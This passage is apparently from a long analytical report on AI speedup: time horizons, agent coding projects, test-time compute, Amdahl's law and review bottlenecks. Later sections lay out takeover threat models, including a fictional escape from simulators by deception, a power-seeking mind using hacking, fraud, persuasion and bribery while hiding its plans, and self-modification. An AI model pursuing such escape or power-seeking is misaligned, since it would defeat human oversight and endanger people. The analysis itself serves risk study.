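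METR is better known for its "time horizon". To calculate it, METR records how long each task takes a person, then fits a curve showing how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human working time at which that chance is one half. An agent with a 12-hour horizon might take two hours to finish a 12-hour task, or twenty. METR (2026) explains that the horizon refers to an amount of serial human labour, not to how long an AI system can work independently. Horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months before that explanation appeared, but this does not show whether agents had become faster. Many people, and even AI companies, misread the horizon as a measure of speed or stamina. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), for example, says METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, "could work for" at least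 16 hours.

Anthropic's essay also describes a test in which the company gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make it run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the same code four times faster. The result shows that Mythos Preview is much better than a person at this kind of optimisation, but s cannot be calculated from these figures because they measure how fast the code runs, not how long the model took to rewrite it. Anthropic also warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was and does not represent a real-world training speedup.

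In one of Anthropic's examples, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the faulty setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days, or 16 to 24 working hours, which would make Claude about 8 to 12 times faster. However, nobody timed a person on the same fault, and Anthropic is unlikely to have chosen a slow example for its essay.

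Anthropic gave both people and AI agents an open problem in AI safety: how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do. A group of agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time. The researchers spent about 80 hours between them if they worked normal weeks, so the agents used about ten times as many. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

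### The Bun port

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is the most detailed public account of AI agents doing a large job quickly. Bun is a popular program for running JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. The work took 11 days in May 2026 and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and nobody has tested his estimate by doing the translation by hand.

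If his estimate is right, the agents finished the job in about one thirty-third of the time the team would have needed, and about one hundredth of the three years a single engineer would have needed. But Sumner had up to 64 agents working at once, and they could run day and night, about 4.4 times as many hours a year as a person works. Multiplying 64 by 4.4 gives about 280 times the working hours of one engineer, nearly three times the hundredfold speedup. The average agent therefore did only about a third as much per hour as an engineer would have done.

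That fraction is a rough lower estimate, since Sumner did not keep all 64 agents busy the whole time. The machine's disk sometimes froze for minutes, and early on the agents undid one another's changes. If only half the agents were running on average, each running agent did about 70 per cent as much per hour as an engineer. Their combined output of 690 million tokens also suggests that they spent a lot of time waiting, since it averages only 11 tokens per second per agent. Most of the agents were not writing new code, because for each one that did, Sumner assigned two to look for mistakes and another to apply the corrections.

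A single agent writing 54 tokens per second would have needed 148 days just to produce that many tokens. At 750 tokens per second it would have needed 11 days, though it would still have had to wait for the code to compile and the tests to run.

The port was also unusually easy to divide up. Bun's code was in 1,448 files, which agents could translate in parallel, and its existing tests made more than a million checks. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation itself took about two days and fixing the compiler errors took about 12 hours. Most of the remaining time was spent getting the program to run and pass its tests on six kinds of computer. Sumner spent three hours planning the translation with Claude and watched over the agents for most of the 11 days. The new version passed every test but introduced 19 known faults,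 which the team has since fixed.

Other programmers at Anthropic report similar projects. In a single month, individual developers moved ten packages, each with tens to hundreds of thousands of lines of code, work that the company says used to take years. These projects show how much one person can do by directing many agents, but that doesn't mean any single agent works dozens of times faster than a programmer.

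### Speedup factors for different kinds of work

For reading and writing alone, s ranges from about ten to several hundred, and it exceeds a thousand when AI running on the fastest chips is compared with a person typing. For self-contained programming tasks that an agent can complete, the best general estimate is that the agent works several times faster than a person, and faster hardware should raise that figure. If an agent on an ordinary service works five times faster than a person, and Cerebras's speedups of 5.6 to 6.9 times carry over to the same tasks, s would be about 30. This figure is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that slow tools delay the agent no more than they did in Cerebras's tests.

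There is no useful value of s yet for choosing which problems to work on. Anthropic still finds large gaps between Claude's judgement and that of skilled people, and a quick choice doesn't count as faster work if it is wrong.

None of the systems described here comes close to s = 1,000 on whole tasks. An agent that works five times faster than a person while producing 54 tokens per second would have to produce about 11,000 per second to reach that speed, and its tools would have to speed up by the same factor. A model with 80 layers that produces one token at a time would then have about 1.2 microseconds per layer, barely longer than a message takes to pass between two neighbouring chips in Erdil's example.

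## Whether faster thinking amounts to greater ability

Thinking thirty times faster than a person gives an agent no extra power if the additional thinking produces nothing useful. Vinge illustrated this by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed and asking whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take about nine hours, but few people would expect the dog to have discovered arithmetic by the end.

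Vinge used the dog to warn that even a person thinking a million times faster might compare with a better kind of mind as the dog compares with us. He also doubted that a fast human mind would last, guessing that it would "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time, or tens of thousands of years of its own. He thought that even in the kindest future, a mind whose capacity never grew would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years.

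The comparison with a dog is imperfect. Human beings had roughly their present brains for about a hundred thousand years before anyone wrote down a law of physics. In that time, each generation inherited and added to a stock of language, writing and methods. A fast person could add to this stock too, but a dog could not, however long it lived. Perhaps there is a threshold of ability above which enough time makes up for any lack of brilliance, and people are above it but dogs are not.

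### Whether a fast enough person could match any mind

The theory of computation offers an argument for such a threshold. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. Given enough tape and time, it can carry out any calculation that any other computer can. Bostrom (1997), in *Genius dogs*, pointed out that a person of normal intelligence can follow such rules by hand. He assumed that brains do nothing that a computer couldn't do in principle. If so, a person with enough scrap paper, time and patience could work through the program of any superintelligence. If that person were sped up enough, they would get the results as quickly as the superintelligence would.

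He then extended the recipe to dogs, not entirely seriously. Trainers teach twenty poodles the basic operations of a Turing machine, with coloured lights as the input and a push of the paw as the output. Engineers copy the poodles' brains into a planet-sized computer, where the dogs run up and down a virtual tape that holds both the instructions and the intermediate results. Bored dogs make mistakes, so the majority decides each step, and any dog that disagrees gets a virtual electric shock. If the program on the tape is a model of a human genius's brain, the dogs together produce works of genius.

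Poodles acting as switches in a machine that ran a superintelligent program would not understand what it was doing. Electronic switches could do the same job, so the intelligence lies in the program. People facing such a machine would have reason to care where the program came from, but not what the poodles understood. A fast person could run a superintelligence's program if they already had it, but otherwise they would have to invent it, and Bostrom's argument does not show that they could.

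Emulating a brain by hand would also take too many steps to be practical. The lowest estimate of the computing needed to emulate a human brain is 10^18 operations a second. At one second per operation, a person would need 10^18 seconds, or about 32 billion years, to work through one second of somebody else's thought. A person sped up a millionfold would still need about 32,000 years. Any computer powerful enough to run the person at that speed could run the emulation directly with far less computation.

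Some problems grow so quickly that no speedup makes much difference. Checking every combination of n yes-or-no choices takes 2^n steps, so in the same clock time a mind with speedup factor s can handle only

extra choices = log₂(s)

more than before. That is ten more choices at s = 1,000 and twenty more at s = 1,000,000. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a player who examined all of them would see less than four moves further ahead with a millionfold speedup, counting each side's move separately. Good players see further than that by ignoring most of the moves, which takes judgement rather than speed.

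Memory and boredom are problems too. After a subjective century of reading, a person would depend on notes that take time to find and reread. Voting among twenty bored poodles would still let many errors through. If each dog errs independently on one step in ten, at least half of them will be wrong on about seven steps in every million, and each second of simulated thought takes 10^18 steps. Eighty dogs would reduce this to less than one error per simulated second, provided they didn't all lose interest at the same point on the tape. The owner of a bored emulation could go back to a rested copy, but that copy would know only what its predecessor had written down.

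### Speed with patience

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case for what speed and patience can do in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008). It is set on an Earth much like ours, except that the average person would score 140 on our IQ tests. The stars begin to flicker, one every second, and over about seven weeks the flickers form a grid of some 4.2 million binary digits. The next grid arrives ten years later. By the third, physicists have worked out much of the physics of the world that the grids depict.

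Much later, people realise that slow-thinking aliens are running their universe as a simulation and trying to teach them the word "rock". They study the aliens' psychology, pretend to be stupid and talk their way onto the aliens' internet. They then trick one alien into mixing chemicals that build microscopic machines. The escape takes three alien days from the first real conversation, or half a billion human years.

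Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that even Einstein made very poor use of the evidence he had. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. The early part of the story makes it plausible that a patient civilisation could learn far more from a little data than one person would at a glance, but the people in it have many advantages besides patience.

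Yudkowsky's people fit half a billion years into three days, a speedup of about 60 billion. A speedup of one million, 60,000 times smaller, would already confine an emulation to a box 0.4 metres wide. Yudkowsky also sets a whole planet to work, with a potential Einstein in every thousand people. A million scientists studying each grid for ten years would put in ten million years of work. One emulation at s = 1,000 would need 10,000 years to match them. Ten thousand such emulations would need one year, but even on the lowest estimate of their energy use, they would need more electricity than the whole world produces.

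The people in the story also cooperate perfectly. They carry out one secret plan for about a hundred thousand times the length of written history. For most of that time, the Earth is run by nine geniuses, all clones chosen because they work well together. A hundred million more people are born, serve and enter cold storage, and none of them reveals the plan. Yudkowsky also makes the aliens less intelligent than the people, so that an alien Einstein might be one of our undergraduates, and he concludes that the people were both smarter and faster. His story therefore can't show what speed would achieve without the advantage in intelligence.

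Yudkowsky himself notes that one binary digit can rule out, on average, at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, and that a digit unrelated to a question provides no information about it. Someone could learn about gravity by watching an apple fall, but could not work out its owner's password from the apple, however long they studied it. Even in the story, people have to read the aliens' physics papers and use their laboratories before they can act.

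### Practice and feedback

Human experts succeed mostly through experience rather than by thinking for longer. In the research on expertise that Sotala reviews in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, a novice reasons through the options and often still chooses badly, while an expert recognises the kind of situation and knows what to do. In one case, a fire crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out just before the floor collapsed into a burning basement he didn't know about. The room had been too hot and too quiet for a kitchen fire. Somebody with no experience of fires could have thought about that room for a subjective week without knowing that the quiet mattered.

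Such skill comes from practice with feedback, and some jobs provide very little. Sotala reproduces a 1992 list by the psychologist James Shanteau, who sorted professions by how well their experienced members perform. Weather forecasters, chess masters, mathematicians and test pilots do well, while clinical psychologists, stock brokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts do badly. A forecaster learns within a day or so whether it rained, but an analyst may never find out whether a judgement was right. Thinking a thousand times faster would not supply that feedback, so the analyst would make the same mistakes faster.

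In some fields, a digital mind can get feedback faster than humans do. A digital chess player can practise against a copy of itself, and a digital mathematician can send each proof to a program that checks it, so both could spend subjective years improving without needing anything outside the computer. But a test pilot needs an aircraft or a very good simulator, and may have to wait for experiments to find out whether the simulator is accurate.

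### Longer thinking in AI systems

AI developers can measure how extra thinking affects performance by giving the same model more or less test-time compute, which is the computing a model uses while working on an answer rather than during training. They can increase it by letting one chain of reasoning run longer or by running many attempts in parallel and choosing among the results.

In 2024, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, showed a common pattern of diminishing returns. Each tenfold increase in the computing used per answer added roughly the same number of percentage points to its accuracy on a school mathematics contest. Parallel attempts had a similar effect. The model scored 74 per cent with one answer per problem, 83 per cent when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93 per cent when a scoring program chose among 1,000. If each tenfold increase in thinking adds ten points,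 a mind running at s = 1,000 gains only thirty points from its entire speed advantage.

A likely reason for the logarithm is that problems differ enormously in difficulty. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a one in five chance of solving a problem, ten attempts are usually enough, but if the chance is one in a thousand, about 700 are needed for even odds. When the chances for a set of problems are spread evenly over many powers of ten, each tenfold increase in attempts therefore leads to about the same number of additional solutions. If the chance is zero, the problem stays unsolved however many attempts are made.

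Companies rarely publish enough to test this on hard research problems. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing open problems. Willison (2026) noted that the company claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each result, but had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without getting a result.

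*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports failures as well as successes. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions, chose 68 conjectures still open in August 2026 that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Each AI model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300, a limit of 72 hours and no human help. It had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures, and four other leading models solved none.

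Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the test, then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets or a different set-up. Astra eventually solved five of the 68.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| No. 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| No. 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
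| No. 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| No. 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |
| 56 of the other 63 | 0 of 172 | – | – |

All these attempts together cost more than $220,000, about eleven times the original run's $20,000 or so, and produced two and a half times as many solutions. The original run allows a cleaner comparison because some of its attempts accidentally overspent. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software undercounted the spending, and the attempts that hit the limit had really used $545 to $572 each. Nearly doubling the budget in this way raised the total from two solutions to three, though Adamczewski and Bloom left the third, of conjecture No. 1 at $405, out of the score.

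There are too few solutions to show whether returns follow a logarithm or some other curve. Trying again did help with conjectures that Astra could solve some of the time, but it hardly helped with the rest. If each of the 172 failed attempts had had even a 1.7 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one solution would have been about 95 per cent. Some failures may have come from writing the proof in Lean rather than from the mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier 18-page proof whose Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines.

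### One long chain or many attempts

Slow minds can make parallel attempts at a problem, so evidence that such attempts help suggests that copies are valuable, rather than speed. Parallel attempts also require some way to recognise a correct answer. The Lean checker does this for proofs, but nothing comparable exists for a business plan or a peace treaty.

AI companies have used both methods. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, Google used a version of its Gemini model that explored several solutions at once and combined them. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes the company contrasting this with "a single, linear chain of thought". The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold* reported that OpenAI's model reasoned for hours at a time within the contest's two 4.5-hour sessions, and that there were hints it might have been several agents working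 together.

In the scored run, Astra's failed attempts on the Erdős conjectures all ended because the money ran out rather than because they reached the 72-hour limit. With hardware that produced tokens ten times faster at the same price, Astra would have found its two solutions in about an hour and a half each instead of 15 or 16 hours, but the same 66 conjectures would have remained unsolved.

A better model made more difference than more thinking. GPT-5.6 Sol costs about half as much per token as Astra, so its $300 bought roughly twice as much thinking on each conjecture, but it solved none of them. One attempt per conjecture is weak evidence about Sol, but Astra solved No. 74 and No. 126 on all ten of its tries. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them in a single release of proofs from OpenAI that month. Slashdot's *OpenAI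 Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that an unreleased model produced almost all of its results with a single agent and a single prompt. This suggests that the results came from a more capable model rather than more attempts, although a single agent can also think for a very long time.

People had plenty of time for some of these problems and still missed the solution. In April 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solved another Erdős problem, No. 1196, in about 80 minutes. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that the work revealed a previously undescribed connection between two areas of mathematics. Kevin Barreto, who was about to join OpenAI, said that mathematicians had overlooked the key technique despite years of work on the problem.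 They lacked an idea, and thinking faster might only have led them to try the same approaches sooner.

### Problems on which extra time helps

Extra thinking time helps most when the thinker already has the relevant facts, can tell a right answer from a wrong one, and can reach the answer by familiar kinds of steps. Many proofs meet these conditions, as does making a program run faster or finding a flaw in its code. Finding flaws can also give the thinker power, because computers control so much else. A fast mind of ordinary talent could do a great deal of harm this way without having any original ideas.

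Faster thinking would improve forecasting, but only up to a point. In a contest Sotala describes, the best amateur forecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other contestants predicted events 100 days away. They broke each question into parts and researched them one by one, a slow method that a fast mind could carry much further. But the accuracy of political forecasts falls towards chance at three to five years, and in chaotic systems such as the weather, small errors keep growing. If an error doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only ten days, and thinking faster does not improve the measurements.

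War is harder to classify. Sotala reports that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein grouped it with poker, as a field where outcomes are very uncertain but the best moves reliably improve the odds. A fast planner could therefore gain an advantage over a slow one without being able to predict who would win. This advantage would be smaller where the outcome depended on something the planner could not find out, such as whether an enemy general would obey an order.

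Extra thinking time is least reliably useful when nobody yet knows what to work on. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their test measures problem solving, not problem finding. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the statement of a crucial intermediate result than to prove it. A mind working at any speed can use a proof checker to catch bad proofs, but the checker won't show whether a question matters, so a fast mind could spend a subjective century on one that doesn't.

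## Delays that faster thinking cannot remove

A proof checker can check a proof within minutes, but a digital farmer testing a new fertiliser has to wait for the wheat to grow. At s = 1,000, a four-month season lasts 333 subjective years. Amdahl's law quantifies how much such waiting limits the gain from faster thinking. It is named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of the work they can share.

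Let f be the share of a task's original time that faster thinking cannot shorten, and s the speedup factor for everything else. Then

overall speedup = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

Suppose a fraction f of the time a task takes goes to steps that faster thinking cannot shorten, and the rest of the task runs s times faster. The whole task then goes 1/(f + (1 − f)/s) times faster. If f = 0.1 and s = 1,000, the task goes about 9.9 times faster. Raising s further hardly helps, because the overall speedup can never exceed 1/f, which here is 10.

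| Share of time spent waiting (f) | s = 10 | s = 1,000 | s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 0.1 | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 0.01 | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |
| 0.001 | 9.9 times | 500 times | 999 times |

A mind that thinks a thousand times faster would finish an eight-hour job five hundred times faster only if no more than about 29 seconds of the original eight hours were waiting.

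Suppose a clinical trial takes four years: one to recruit patients, two to follow them, and one for design, analysis and paperwork. Faster thinking shortens only the last of these, so f is 0.75 and the trial still takes at least three years at any speed. Software projects involve less waiting. Suppose one takes ten weeks, with seven spent writing and fixing code and three spent waiting for colleagues to review it and customers to answer questions. An agent 30 times faster than a person, the figure calculated earlier for the fastest hardware, would finish in under 23 days instead of 70. Raising s from 30 to 1,000 would save only about another day and a half.

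Cutting the waiting would help much more. If the trial recruited through four times as many hospitals and used a blood test that predicted the outcome after six months, it would take nine months. If automated reviewers replaced the colleagues and cut the software project's waiting to one day, the agent at s = 30 would finish in under three days. The dispute about fast minds is therefore largely about how far they could reduce f.

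### The objection from the physical world

In 2008 the technology writer Kevin Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. His essay *Thinkism*, on The Technium, responds to a scenario in which a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's spare computers, learns within hours to design artificial proteins, and orders them by email from a dozen laboratories. Two days later, the proteins assemble themselves into a nanotechnology device. Kelly replied that nobody could discover how cells age by reading every published paper and thinking hard, because the papers don't contain enough data. The missing experiments take "calendar time". A computer model of a cell can run faster than the cell, but researchers still have to check it against real cells.

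Part of the scenario has since become much easier. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, quickly predicts the shapes of many natural proteins, whereas finding one protein's shape in a laboratory could take months or years. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over several decades. Kelly was right that somebody had to do the experiments, but once the results existed, computing could replace a lot of further laboratory work.

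Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a more detailed account in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He lists five things that would still limit it: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, constraints from humans such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Only some of these are delays that belong in f. Chaos, for example, limits what a mind can predict at all, so waiting longer would not help.

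Amodei nevertheless expects such an AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He argues that a few discoveries drive most of the progress and that the same few researchers often make them, which suggests that talent is scarcer than laboratory time. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. That delay came from a missing idea rather than from the time cells take to grow. But Amodei is very sceptical that AI could achieve a century's progress in one year, because experiments and new equipment need a certain number of rounds, each of which takes time.

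A tenfold gain at s = 100 would mean, by Amdahl's law, that unavoidable waiting takes up only about 9 per cent of the time that biological research takes now. Amodei doesn't derive his estimate this way, and he also relies on the extra work that millions of copies could do. For a single drug that takes years to test in patients, 9 per cent would be far too low. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, instead doubts that anyone can be confident these bottlenecks are unavoidable. Amodei largely agrees about the long run, because he expects intelligence to find ways round most of the limits over time, though not round the laws of physics.

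In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the longest delays come after a technology has been invented. They expect that turning AI methods into useful products, and then getting people and organisations to adopt them, will each take decades, however fast the methods improve. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar cycle of practice and improvement, but it took them more than two decades because mistakes on real roads can kill people. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines.

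Programmers have taken up AI much faster than factory owners took up electricity. The first widely used AI coding assistant appeared in June 2022, and in a 2026 survey more than 70 per cent of developers said they used AI daily. Slow adoption is also better evidence about useful products than about threats. A hospital can refuse to buy a diagnostic program until it has proved safe, but a program that breaks into the hospital's computers can do harm without the hospital adopting it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies.

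### Ways to shorten the wait

Choosing experiments well can greatly lower f. Suppose one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and each test takes a week. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 weeks on average. A researcher who tests half of the remaining compounds together each week, and keeps whichever half contains the right one, needs ten weeks. A faster method is to give each compound a different ten-digit binary number and make ten mixtures, one for each digit, each containing every compound with a 1 in that place. The researcher tests all ten mixtures at once, and after one week the mixtures that killed the bacterium show which digits of the right compound's number are 1s. This works only if the compounds don't interfere with one another, but it uses the same bacteria and equipment as the slow method.

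Running more experiments in parallel often raises throughput without shortening any of them. A hundred laboratories can test a hundred drugs at once, but a side effect that takes two years to appear still takes two years. Parallel work lowers f when the delay depends on the number of subjects. A vaccine trial, for example, usually ends when enough volunteers have caught the disease, so doubling the number of volunteers roughly halves that part of the wait. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks about two months would arguably have been enough.

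An accurate simulation removes the need to wait for physical experiments on whatever it models. Engineers can test thousands of wing shapes on a computer because they understand airflow well, but nobody understands the human body well enough to replace drug trials with simulations. A fast mind might write a better model of the body, but it would still have to check that model against real patients, which is the problem Kelly describes.

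Faster machinery lowers f too. A robot laboratory can run for 168 hours a week instead of 40, and small machines can move more quickly than large ones, as Hanson's 7-millimetre body illustrates. But human cells in a dish typically take about a day to divide, however quickly a robot handles them. Existing factories also have to build the first version of the new machinery, at their current speed.

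A digital mind without a body could hire people to do physical work. Hiring a thousand technicians raises throughput, but each still works at human speed. At s = 1,000, a technician who takes ten seconds to answer a question keeps the mind waiting for nearly three subjective hours. Persuading an official to skip an inspection, by contrast, removes a delay altogether. Amodei's human constraints apply to an AI that doesn't want to break laws or hurt anyone. A mind without those scruples could ignore permits, consent forms and safety trials, so f might be lowest for the minds that people have most reason to fear. But such a mind would lose some of the time it saved by having to hide what it was doing.

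### What happened when writing code became faster

Software is a good test of these arguments, because AI has made writing code much faster while people still do much of the checking and releasing. Programmers usually submit code as a pull request, a set of changes that colleagues review before it joins the main program. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal to double the number of pull requests per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

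Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. AI accounted for only part of this increase. When the researchers compared each developer with their own earlier output and allowed for company-wide changes, their main estimate of AI's effect was 1.46 times. Some stricter statistical methods gave a much smaller average effect, and developers chose when to start using AI. The company also gave them unlimited AI tools, so the gain is probably larger than most companies would see.

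The company's developers produced more code per month, but reviewing did not keep up. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times the baseline, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Pull requests labelled as written by AI took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to a decision than comparable ones without the label.

The company coped mainly by reducing human review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviews rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Developers did not later have to undo a larger share of changes, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and long-term maintenance problems. A company can go faster by removing human checks, which lowers f, and for a while it may see no obvious harm.

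*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research (2026)* found some signs of the same trend in public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. For accounts classed as "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30 per cent, but it was already low, at about 50 per cent, before coding agents were in use.

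In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked at a later stage of the process, finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a finished version for people to use.

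| Output | Autocomplete | Agents that a developer supervises | All tools, including autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | About 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | About 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | About 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | About 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | About 30% |

Leaving out autonomous agents, commits rose by about 145 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. The usual summary slightly exaggerates this gap by giving the rise in coding activity as 180 per cent, which includes the agents' work. The releases figure excludes any effect the agents had, because the study could not isolate it. More new apps appeared, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not increase in any of the four app marketplaces the researchers examined.

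Their model explains how the gains shrink. If the output of one stage grows by a factor A while people's work at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly a stage depends on the one before it, so θ = 0.75 means 1 per cent more input gives about 0.75 per cent more output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. When σ is 0.5, the formula is Amdahl's law, with f equal to 1 − θ. Demirer and colleagues estimate that σ is about 0.25, so extra code makes up for missing human work less well than Amdahl's law implies.

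With the values the researchers use in their model, an unlimited supply of code would increase the next stage's output by at most 59 per cent, and releases by only 9 per cent after all five later stages. That is close to the 10 per cent that autocomplete achieved. Agents did better because they also help with later stages. The researchers fitted the model to a handful of figures for autocomplete and call it highly stylised, so the 9 per cent is a rough guide rather than a ceiling on what AI can do. They also cannot tell how much of the remaining delay would disappear if companies reorganised. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer recommends smaller teams, which would spend less time coordinating.

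### Fields with short and long waits

Some kinds of work depend on the outside world much more than others. The waits in this table are rough estimates, and individual projects vary widely.

| Field | What a fast mind would wait for | Typical length of one wait |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A program to check a proof | Seconds to hours |
| Software | Compiling, tests and human reviewers | Minutes to days |
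| Computer intrusion | Replies from a network, or someone opening a message | Milliseconds to days |
| Persuasion | People reading, answering and changing their minds | Minutes to months |
| Manufacturing | Materials, machine tools and deliveries | Days to years |
| Medicine | Cells, animals and patients | Days to years |
| Construction | Permits, ground works and setting concrete | Weeks to years |

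Breaking into computers and persuading people involve longer waits than mathematics does, but a digital mind could attack thousands of computers or talk to thousands of people at once. It could also do much of the work in advance. To find a flaw in a program, it needs only a copy, which it can study and attack on its own hardware without waiting for anyone. Persuasion is harder to rehearse. At a speedup of s = 1,000, a message left unopened for twelve hours keeps the sender waiting for 500 subjective days. An emulation could pause itself to avoid boredom, but the reply would not come any sooner.

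### Whether the fields with little waiting are enough

A mind seeking power can choose which tasks to attempt. Decades of slow cancer research would not make anyone safer if hacking, fraud and persuasion were enough to take control. Those methods might achieve a lot, because much of what gives people power already exists and can be directed by messages. Banks move money on electronic instructions, computers control power grid equipment, and soldiers follow orders. Coup organisers can use an army's existing tanks if the crews obey them.

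Delays would still slow such a plan. Suppose a group of people would need two years to carry it out, including one month of waiting for others to reply, meet or act. A mind at s = 1,000 would need about a month rather than the 17.5 hours that the speedup alone suggests. It could shorten that month only by finding a plan that depended less on other people, or by persuading them to act sooner.

A secret plan also allows few mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the slow development of self-driving cars to the harm errors can cause on real roads, and the same reasoning applies to an attacker. A digital mind can fail a million times against a copy of a bank's software, but a few clumsy approaches to real officials might lead to an investigation.

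The fields that involve little waiting are least likely to be enough if digital minds are to do without people altogether. Digital minds need electricity, cooling, repairs and eventually new chips, and people operate much of the equipment that supplies these. A mind that killed everyone before robots could do this work would soon stop running. It might still kill everyone if it made a mistake or did not care about its own survival. To keep running without people, it would first need machines to replace the workers, and building enough of them would involve the delays of manufacturing and construction. Until then it would depend on people, but it could pay or persuade them to build the machines.

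## How digital minds could change themselves, and whether human aims would survive

A digital mind that has to wait years for factories could spend the time working on itself. It could move to faster hardware, or copy itself and keep the copies that perform best. It could adjust its parameters, the numbers that set how strongly its parts affect one another, or rewrite its code. It could also build a successor that need not resemble it. These methods require very different amounts of understanding.

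| Change | An emulation that does not understand its own brain | Artificial systems in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster hardware | Could move to any faster computer able to run it | Companies already do this, as with GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips |
| Copying and selecting | Could do it with ordinary tests of performance | Agents do it with versions of their own code |
| Adjusting parameters | Could try changes blindly, and most would do harm | Developers retrain models routinely |
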